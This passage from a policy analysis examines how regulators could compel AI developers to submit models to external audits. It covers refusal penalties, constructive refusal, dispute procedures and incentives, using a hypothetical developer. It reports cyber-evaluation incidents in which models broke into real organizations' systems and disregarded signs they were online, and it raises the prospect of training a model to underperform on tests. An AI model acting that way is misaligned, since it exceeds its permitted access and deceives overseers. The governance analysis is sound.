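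A regulator is more likely to use a sanction that starts small. Suppose Larkfield is already selling Heron when it refuses a test. It gets 14 days to comply. If it still refuses, it cannot take new customers for the next 30 days, which costs it $10 million a day. After that, it has to suspend Heron until it submits to the test. Existing customers would have six weeks to find a substitute, and hospitals could get longer.

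Starting small makes refusal cheaper, which matters if a model will soon be obsolete. If Larkfield planned to replace Heron after 100 days anyway, refusing throughout would cost it $3.1 billion ($300 million in the second stage and $2.8 billion in the third), compared with $4.5 billion for an adverse finding. Larkfield would do better to refuse if it put the chance of an adverse finding above about 69%, assuming the result stayed hidden. The law could remove most of this advantage by blocking Heron's successor until Larkfield had submitted Heron for inspection.

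Another option is a short suspension while a judge reviews the dispute. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the 2012 drug law let FDA inspectors detain medicines they believed were adulterated. A detention can last 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs the time. For AI, a legislature would have to make refusal itself a ground for suspension, because the EU's interim measures and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders both depend on evidence of danger.

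### Models that nobody sells

A release condition doesn't restrict a model that only the developer's staff use, which may be its most capable one. An import alert can't stop a factory from using its own chemicals, and China's rules exempt developers that don't offer their service to the public.

The law could require developers to admit evaluators earlier, for example before they give a new model access to the internet or let it work unsupervised on the company's own systems. This would be harder to enforce than a rule about sales, because the regulator can't see from outside when internal use begins. The regulator would depend on records, inspections and employees willing to report.

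The regulator could also use the products the company does sell as leverage. If Larkfield refused a test of an internal model, the regulator could block its next public release, much as Congress used stock listings to get access to files it couldn't reach directly. This would put real pressure on a developer with $60 billion in sales, but almost none on one that relies on investors' money and has nothing on the market.

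## When does limited or delayed access count as refusal, and when is refusal justified?

A developer that would lose its market by refusing an audit has a reason to agree to one and then make it useless. It can grant access late, limit the evaluator's queries, supply an old version of the model or leave out records. This is constructive refusal, which means defeating an audit through delay or restriction without openly refusing it. But some limits are reasonable. In July 2026, Anthropic paused its hacking tests because its models had broken into real organizations during them. A law on audits has to distinguish obstruction from sensible caution, and do so quickly enough that developers can't use the dispute to delay the test further.

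### Why an open "no" may be rare

Nobody has counted refusals by AI developers, and few developers have yet faced a binding demand for a model. An open refusal is easy to prove, but if a developer delays or gives only partial access, the regulator has to show that the access was inadequate. Companies and governments in other fields have often preferred delay or partial access to open refusal. China never flatly refused American audit inspectors, and Temu let the European Commission into its Dublin office before allegedly failing to answer basic questions.

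Voluntary audits show that the timing of access affects what evaluators can find. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it works as an embedded evaluator, but evaluators can't catch a problem in a model they haven't received.

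Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI has wide exceptions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, says assessors get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company can share a great deal and still keep the right to withhold the most important information. Apollo accepted these terms, so OpenAI isn't refusing access by relying on them. In a compulsory audit, though, exceptions that broad could excuse almost any restriction.

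### A definition from drug inspections

Congress told the FDA to define what counts as delaying, denying, limiting or refusing an inspection, any of which makes a factory's drugs legally adulterated. The agency last revised its guidance in June 2024. The guidance isn't binding, and its categories overlap, but it has years of practical experience behind it:

- Delay includes leaving an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents.
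- Denial is any behavior that prevents inspectors from starting or finishing, including deception. One example is sending the staff home and telling the inspector that the factory isn't producing anything.
- Limiting means preventing an inspection as full as the law allows, for example by stopping production while the inspectors are there.
- Refusal includes doing nothing. A firm refuses inspection if it doesn't unlock a door, or doesn't answer the phone when its employees are clearly at work.

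The FDA's examples translate fairly easily to an audit of Larkfield's model, Heron:

| Category | What a drug factory does | What Larkfield might do | What might excuse Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Postpones an agreed inspection | Grants access three weeks late | The checkpoint is still in training, and Larkfield gives a firm date |
| Limiting | Lets inspectors watch production only briefly | Allows too few queries to finish the tests | A shortage of computing power that also affects customers |
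| Limiting | Deletes columns from a spreadsheet | Withholds the logs of some internal tests | The order doesn't cover those logs |
| Denial | Falsely claims that it makes no drugs | Presents an old version of Heron as the current one | An honest mistake that it corrects at once |
| Refusal | Ignores calls from the inspector | Never assigns an engineer to set up the test | The request never reached the company |

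Most of the FDA's examples depend on what the firm did and whether it has a reasonable explanation, so the agency rarely has to prove a motive. A factory that runs only once a month can ask for a date when inspectors will see it working. A firm can also require inspectors to put on gowns before entering a sterile area. In both cases the inspectors still learn what they came to learn. An AI developer's conditions could be judged the same way, by whether they still let the evaluator find out what the audit was meant to establish.

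Limiting the number of queries can change an evaluator's conclusion. Suppose Heron succeeds at a difficult hacking task once in every 50 attempts. The evaluator has only about an 18% chance of seeing it succeed in 10 attempts, but about a 98% chance in 200. An evaluator limited to 10 would probably report that Heron can't do the task, though a criminal who kept trying could get it to. Even with full access, a model's test performance may understate its ability, so a low score doesn't prove that the developer obstructed the test.

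The guidance also sensibly treats a redaction as unreasonable if it hides something the inspector is entitled to see. The FDA has no right to most pricing, financial and personnel data. An audit order could draw the same line in advance, so that Larkfield might black out salaries and customers' names, but not tests on which Heron scored high enough to cause concern.

### Four remedies for inadequate access

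The EU's ban on constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation is the broadest remedy. It can cover tactics that nobody foresaw, such as a slow connection or a missing software tool. But a company can admit that it imposed a constraint and still deny that the effect was material.

Making the evaluator report any limits on its access, as the FRONTIER Act would, is cheaper and doesn't depend on a fine. A reader who sees that the evaluator had only ten attempts at each task can give the result less weight. Under the House of Representatives text, the IVO's lead partner must also certify that the report leaves out nothing material. But an evaluator can report only the limits it knows about. If Larkfield passes off an old checkpoint as the current one, the evaluator may honestly report that it had full access.

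A senior officer of the developer could sign a certificate stating that the checkpoint was the one named in the order, that nobody had altered it for the test, and that the evaluator had received all the records requested. The regulator could then punish any false statement in the certificate. The FRONTIER Act does not require one.

Developers need to face a penalty for misleading evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act only partly provides one. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in its post-assessment report to the government, but it has no equivalent penalty for lying to the IVO during the assessment. Withholding records would still violate the duty to give access, and the general federal law against false statements might cover some lies. But a direct ban on misleading the IVO would be simpler.

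These remedies work best together, since each covers a weakness in another. The bill already includes duties to give access and to report limits, so a developer's certificate would probably be the most useful addition.

### Security, secrets and unsuitable evaluators

Most good reasons for resisting an audit justify changing how it happens, not canceling it.

The security of the model weights is the strongest common objection, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Larkfield could reasonably decline to send Heron's weights to an evaluator with poorly protected computers. It would have much less reason to stop the same evaluator from testing Heron on Larkfield's own machines. The European Commission must consider an expert's security arrangements before making an appointment, and can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain those arrangements.

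A restriction is also more credible if the company applies it to its own staff. Workers in a sterile drug plant wear gowns, so asking an inspector to wear one isn't obstruction. If Larkfield lets 300 employees use Heron's weights from their desks but says that two evaluators in a locked room would be a security risk, its objection is hard to believe.

Trade secrets justify confidentiality more often than refusal. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to probe their security. They suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarize what the auditors can't read directly. A summary might leave out something important, so someone the auditors trust should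 be able to check a sample against the originals.

Classified work is harder, because showing it to the wrong person may be a crime. If Larkfield adapts Heron for an intelligence agency, the law could require an audit by evaluators with security clearances for that version and an ordinary audit for the original model. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act lets a developer that deploys a model confidentially for national security reasons postpone its public report, but the developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary.

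The bill is less clear about access to classified work. It lets developers impose security measures on compliance auditors to protect national security, but for IVOs it mentions only protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO's right of access presumably wouldn't override the laws on classified information. The regulations should settle this before a developer uses a small government contract to keep evaluators away from its whole business.

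A developer can also fairly object to an evaluator that a rival partly owns, or one that lacks the skill to run the test safely. The remedy is a different evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and an unlimited right to reject evaluators could allow the same shopping. The regulator should therefore require evidence of the problem and choose the replacement itself. A developer that picked its own IVO, as the FRONTIER Act allows, could hardly call it incompetent later unless something had changed.

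### When the test itself is dangerous

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 141,006 test runs, three models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines.

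All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluator. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is normal in capability tests.

External tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company didn't give the exact date, so the suspension lasted at most 39 days. Its internal tests restarted sooner. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept four conditions:

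1. Tests run in a sealed environment, normally without internet access, and the evaluator checks the seal before each evaluation.
2. The evaluator looks for ways out of the environment beforehand and confirms that the model can complete the task without leaving it.
3. The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
4. A live monitor alerts a person and ends the test if the model goes outside those limits.

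No law had required these tests, so Anthropic wasn't refusing a regulator, but its suspension is a good example of what a justified refusal could look like. The danger was real, the pause was temporary, and Anthropic restarted the tests under conditions that addressed what had gone wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also halted some of its own training. A developer that stopped only the outside testers would have a much less convincing case.

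The episode also shows why a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a test is safe. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. While gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating independently under an initial eight-week agreement, Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

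In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. The later finding makes the pause look wiser, but a regulator relying on the company's first account would have misunderstood the danger.

Public evaluators can have accidents too. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A government evaluator should therefore have to show that its test is safe, just as a private one should. This requirement needn't conflict with the EU rule that lets evaluators switch off a developer's logs, because under Anthropic's conditions the evaluators run the live monitor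 themselves.

A developer that considers a test too dangerous should also have to limit similar uses of the model. Larkfield might reasonably refuse a test of a copy of Heron without safeguards while it keeps selling a version with strong ones. But if its engineers use a copy without safeguards every day, Larkfield can hardly claim that a sealed and monitored test of that copy is too risky.

### Who should settle a dispute, and how fast?

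The FRONTIER Act has no special procedure for disputes over access. An IVO can refer a violation to the US Attorney General, who can sue, and a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's commercial life.

The House of Representatives text has faster procedures for other disputes. If an official thinks a company has redacted too much from an assessment, the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and can read the redacted text in private. A developer under a provisional emergency order has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. Suing over an emergency order doesn't automatically suspend it.

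A procedure for audits could borrow from both:

1. **Objection.** Larkfield preserves Heron as soon as it receives the order and has ten days to object. It must name the part it objects to, give its reasons and propose another way to answer the same question.
2. **Interim access.** Everything Larkfield doesn't dispute starts on time. For the rest, the evaluator gets the safest version that still works, such as using the weights on Larkfield's machines. If Larkfield disputes the evaluator's independence, the results stay sealed until the decision.
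3. **Decision.** An administrative judge who doesn't answer to the regulator's enforcement staff decides within 14 days, helped by a technical adviser who works for neither side. In the US, *Patel* requires an opportunity for some neutral review before punishment anyway.
4. **Appeal.** Larkfield can go to court, but must give access in the meantime unless the court orders otherwise.
5. **Fines.** If Larkfield wins, it owes nothing. If it loses, it owes fines from the original deadline. If its objection was reasonable and it gave interim access, the fines start only when it disobeys the decision.

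Sealing the results would avoid the problem in Sun Yang's case, where the swimmer's objection to the testers left no sample to analyze. If the judge found the evaluator unsuitable, a replacement could repeat the test on the preserved model.

Fines alone wouldn't discourage time-wasting. If a baseless objection held up the test for 14 days, Larkfield would owe $14 million at the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate for one violation, but could earn $700 million from Heron in that time. The judge should therefore be able to delay Heron's release or suspend its sales for as many days as the objection wasted.

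### An easy case and a hard one

Suppose an order requires Larkfield to provide the current version of Heron for a hacking test that needs 20,000 queries. Larkfield agrees the same day but supplies a version from four months earlier and allows only 500 queries a day, so the test would take 40 days. It says it is short of computing power, though it is answering millions of customers' queries.

This is clearly constructive refusal, even though Larkfield never says no. The order named the version, Larkfield did not object within ten days, and its customer traffic contradicts its excuse. The fines run from the original deadline. If an officer certified the old version as the current one, Larkfield has also made a false statement. The answer would be different if Larkfield had also been turning customers away and had asked for another week.

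Now suppose the evaluator wants to test Heron on the live internet, because the evaluator's sealed network is too simple for a test there to settle the question in the order. Larkfield objects because, two months earlier, the same evaluator misconfigured a test and another company's model got into a hospital's servers. Larkfield offers a sealed test instead. The evaluator has since fixed the fault and replies that a sealed test would miss the ability it has to measure.

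Both have a point. The sealed test should start immediately, while the technical adviser checks the evaluator's repairs. If the evaluator's monitor can reliably keep Heron to the permitted targets, the judge could allow a few closely supervised runs online. Otherwise, the online test should wait, and Larkfield should owe nothing for objecting. The evaluator's report would then state that nobody had tested Heron online, and Larkfield couldn't present the sealed result as proof that Heron was safe there.

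The judge would still have to decide what Larkfield may do with Heron in the meantime. Customers could probably keep using the version with safeguards. But if Larkfield's engineers run Heron online without safeguards, their use carries the same danger that keeps the evaluator offline. The judge should make them disconnect that version until someone can test it safely. This would also give Larkfield a reason to help the evaluator get its monitor working.

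## Should failing a capability audit be punished, and submission rewarded?

If a capability audit finds a bad result, the law should require the developer to add safeguards and fine it for failing to add them, not for the result itself. When a company has to pay for what a test finds, it has a reason to avoid testing, as American regulators learned with pollution. Rewards for submitting, such as protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts, can help, but they appeal most to companies that expect to pass.

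### Three responses to an adverse finding

When evaluators find that Heron can solve fourteen hacking tasks, a law could respond in three ways:

1. Fine Larkfield for the result.
2. Require Larkfield to add safeguards, and restrict Heron until it does.
3. Fine Larkfield only if it ignores that requirement.

The last two work together, and the EU's AI Act already combines them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that doesn't meet high safety standards. An aircraft maker whose new plane fails a test must fix the plane before selling it, but normally isn't fined for the failure.

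Fining Larkfield for failing an audit is hard to justify as punishment, because the company may have broken no rule. The fine would also make refusing the audit more attractive. If an adverse finding brought a $1 billion fine on top of the $4.5 billion Larkfield would lose from delay, the penalty for refusing would have to rise from $4.51 billion to $5.51 billion to make every developer in its position submit.

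Such a fine would probably also make the audits less reliable. Larkfield would have more reason to train Heron to do badly on the evaluators' tests, and evaluators might hesitate to report a borderline result if they expected to have to defend it in court.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state, which would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't disclosed them, used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of why companies investigate themselves too little.

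In the model, a company can't fix a problem until it has investigated. But investigating also makes the regulator more likely to find out about the problem, because it creates records that a court can demand and informs employees who might talk.

In an invented example, Larkfield's model Heron has a flaw in its safeguards that will cause $100 million of harm and would cost $60 million to fix. The regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the flaw if Larkfield investigates, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The fine is $200 million. If Larkfield investigates and leaves the flaw alone, its expected fine is $100 million, so it does better to fix the flaw. If it never investigates, its expected fine is only $40 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so Larkfield does better not to investigate, even if investigating is free.

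Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. If that fine were $500 million, Larkfield would expect to pay $100 million for the flaw even if it never looked, so it would no longer save money by not looking.

Regulators often can't tell how hard a company looked for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest basing the fine on what regulators can see: how they discovered the problem, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it. An AI regulator may have better evidence, because a compliance auditor can read the developer's test logs. The regulator could then penalize Larkfield for running weak tests rather than for Heron's score. But Larkfield did run the tests it had promised, so the law would first have to specify how thorough a developer's own tests must be.

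### A discount for reporting

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider offenders who already know what they have done. They propose that an offender who confesses should pay the fine it would expect on average if it stayed silent, or slightly less. If the fine is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, a company that reports itself pays $20 million. It has no more reason to break the rule than before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating it. A company that dislikes risk also benefits from swapping an uncertain fine for a certain one.

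The discount works only if the regulator keeps investigating companies that report nothing. If silence were safe, nobody would pay $20 million to confess.

A discount for reporting also doesn't help with problems a company hasn't discovered. Larkfield can't report that Heron solves fourteen tasks if its own tests found only two. Even with a generous discount, a regulator would have to make developers test their models properly or give access to someone who will.

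Kaplow and Shavell were writing about harmful acts, and training a capable model isn't harmful in itself. Their discount fits better where a developer has broken a rule. If Larkfield discovered that it had released Heron without a promised safeguard, it could tell the regulator immediately and pay less than if someone else had found out.

### Should failing cost anything?

If failing an audit carried no penalty, developers might put less effort into safety beforehand. Larkfield could hand over Heron with few safeguards, wait for the evaluators' list of problems and fix only those. The evaluators would be doing Larkfield's testing for it, and anything they missed would remain. Larkfield would also have less reason to keep a model from learning dangerous skills, for example by leaving some research on pathogens out of its training data.

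This is a good argument for making failure cost something, but a restriction on the model already does that. Unlike a fixed fine, it can also reward preparation. If Larkfield already had strong safeguards and evaluators could confirm within ten days that they worked, the delay would cost $500 million instead of $4.5 billion. That $4 billion difference would give Larkfield an incentive to build the safeguards early.

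A shorter delay for prepared developers would also make them more willing to submit. If Larkfield expected to lose only $500 million from an adverse finding, a 50% chance of the maximum EU fine would be enough to make it submit, no matter how likely the finding was.

The argument for an additional penalty is stronger when a bad audit result leads to no restriction. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might be able to reject an evaluator's recommendations without penalty. The simplest remedy is to make the important recommendations binding.

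### Did leniency work for polluters?

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines to companies that report their own violations. Its fines have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back what the company gained from it. A company that finds a violation through regular audits can avoid the first part entirely, but still owes the second. Under the 2000 version of the policy, it has to disclose the violation within 21 days, correct it within 60 and take steps to prevent another. If it found the violation some other way, it gets 75% off the first part. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations or those that may cause serious harm.

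By October 1999 about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA presented this as a success, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, looked at what the companies had disclosed. They compared about 3,400 violations handled under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement:

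| Type of violation | Disclosed under the audit policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. These notices can matter, because firefighters need to know where the acid is. But the fines the EPA proposed before any discount also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

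Some of the gap probably comes from the policy's terms, because companies got no discount for violations that might cause serious harm. The comparison also omits any emissions that companies found and fixed without telling anyone. Other evidence is more encouraging. Hazardous-waste facilities seem to have complied better under federal and state audit policies, and companies that voluntarily disclosed violations improved their records afterwards.

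Many states went further than the EPA. Some gave companies a "privilege" that kept self-audit documents out of court, and some gave them immunity from penalties for violations they reported. The economists Guerrero and Innes studied industries in different states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging companies to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased toxic pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it.

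These results support leniency toward companies that look for problems, as long as those companies still have a reason to avoid causing them. The results don't support relying on voluntary disclosure to reveal the worst problems. A developer could build a good record with the regulator by reporting only minor incidents while keeping evaluators away from its most dangerous model.

### What California offers in return for an audit

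California is regulating AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, allows only auditors on a state register to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Newsom has since ordered the state to open the register during 2027.

A registered auditor can't take on an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the auditor also can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it. The final law stops them only from seeking or accepting a job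 there during the audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The state can designate an auditor as an IVO if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may charge the company it audits a market rate, but can't let the payment depend on the result. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for choosing IVOs.

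Both laws define a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. So a group that only tests what models can do apparently wouldn't need to register.

SB 813 also says that it doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes several earlier California bills that lost their audit requirements or failed. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that AI auditing had no established standards and too few resources for such complex work. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how. Once the state has a register and standards, opponents of compulsory audits will no longer be able to cite that lack of rules.

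The legal benefit of an audit is small. Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so the injured person can still win. A company could probably have offered the audit as evidence without this clause. The clause also isn't limited to defendants, so a plaintiff might use a critical report to show that the company knew about a danger. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

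Earlier versions of SB 813 offered much more, through two legal protections that legislators later removed. One would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved body had certified its model. A later version would only have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

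### Protection from lawsuits

A strong legal shield would encourage developers to submit, but it could also make them less careful. Suppose a safeguard would cost Larkfield $50 million and lower the chance that Heron causes $2 billion of damage from 10% to 5%. If Larkfield has to pay for the damage, the safeguard saves it $100 million on average and is worth buying. If an audit protects Larkfield from all such claims, the safeguard saves it nothing in court, and Larkfield would look for the cheapest audit that came with the shield.

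Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protecting developers is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards couldn't plausibly have prevented.

A law could protect an audited developer only against legal claims about risks that the evaluator tested, in the model version it tested. The developer would then have a reason to want a thorough audit, because a wider audit would protect it against more claims. It would lose the protection if it ignored the evaluator's recommendations.

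A limited privilege might also help. It would let a developer that fixed a problem on time keep the audit report out of a later lawsuit, but injured people could still use the company's other records. This would address the fear that an audit mostly produces evidence for plaintiffs. The state pollution laws suggest that such a privilege can encourage testing, though polluters audited themselves and a frontier developer would have to admit outsiders.

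Evaluators may need protection more than developers do. A small evaluator could face a ruinous lawsuit if its findings lowered a developer's share price, so it might decline to audit the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, provided that an injured person can always sue either the developer or the auditor.

### Government contracts and insurance

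Governments can also reward developers by buying only from those that submit to audits. Similarly, under a US program called FedRAMP, cloud providers have generally had to pass an independent security assessment before federal agencies could use their services. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits before governments buy AI, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defense.

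The effect depends on how much the developer would lose. If refusing an audit cost Larkfield a government contract worth $200 million in profit, on top of a $90 million fine, its refusal threshold would rise from 1.8% to about 6%. That helps, but Larkfield would still refuse unless it was about 94% sure of a good result. The threat of losing government contracts wouldn't affect a developer that sells nothing to governments.

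Insurers have long required inspections. In the 19th century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company insured boilers and sent its own engineers to inspect them, so an owner who refused inspection could expect to go without its insurance. Insurers could similarly ask to see an audit before covering an AI developer or the businesses that use its models.

Insurance for AI is less settled. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI harms from their policies, while others sell policies designed to cover them. The researchers expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer can estimate the cost of a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, but it has no good way to set a premium for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and it couldn't pay for the damage. Cheaper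 insurance is therefore unlikely to persuade Larkfield to accept a biology test.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers public promises to mandatory audits. In its view, the White House Accord lets companies and the government adapt as the technology changes. Developers can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the auditor may find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit can help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks them.

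Cato also doubts the standard because a new developer that never signed might face no consequences for ignoring it, and smaller companies had no say in writing it. The document doesn't say which penalties the government may impose, or whether a good audit protects a company from them. Cato worries that this gives the administration wide discretion to punish companies without much justification.

A law can make submission compulsory and still let evaluators choose the tests. That flexibility is useful while evaluators are still working out how to test these models, because tests fixed in law today could soon be the wrong ones. A voluntary system can't bind a developer that makes no commitment, and developers with the most to hide have the least reason to make one. The pollution disclosures are consistent with this, since companies mostly reported paperwork violations.

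### Combining rewards with refusal penalties

A reward for submitting works like a refusal penalty of the same size, because a developer that refuses loses the reward. If R is the reward, the threshold becomes:

p* = (S + R − c) / ((1 − d)L)

A reward only for passing is weaker, because a developer that fails an audit loses it as well:

p* = (S + R − c) / ((1 − d)L + R)

The table shows Larkfield's threshold with a reward worth $500 million, assuming again that the finding would stay hidden if it refused:

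| Expected refusal penalty | No reward | Reward for submitting | Reward only for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 1.8% | 13% | 12% |
| $900 million | 20% | 31% | 28% |
| $4.5 billion | 99.8% | Every developer submits | 99.8% |

Rewarding developers for submitting to an audit and rewarding them for passing it have similar effects on those that expect to pass. But a reward for passing, however large, gives a developer that is certain to fail no reason to submit. To attract that developer, the reward has to be available whatever the result. A government contract should therefore depend on taking the test and adding any safeguards it shows are necessary, not on the first score.

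Rewards can also be expensive. With no refusal penalty, a government would have to offer $4.51 billion per audit to get every developer in Larkfield's position to submit, and it would have to pay developers with harmless models too. A refusal penalty of that size costs taxpayers little if everyone submits, because the government doesn't have to collect it.

A better use of public money is to pay the audit's $10 million cost, which would remove one innocent reason for refusing.
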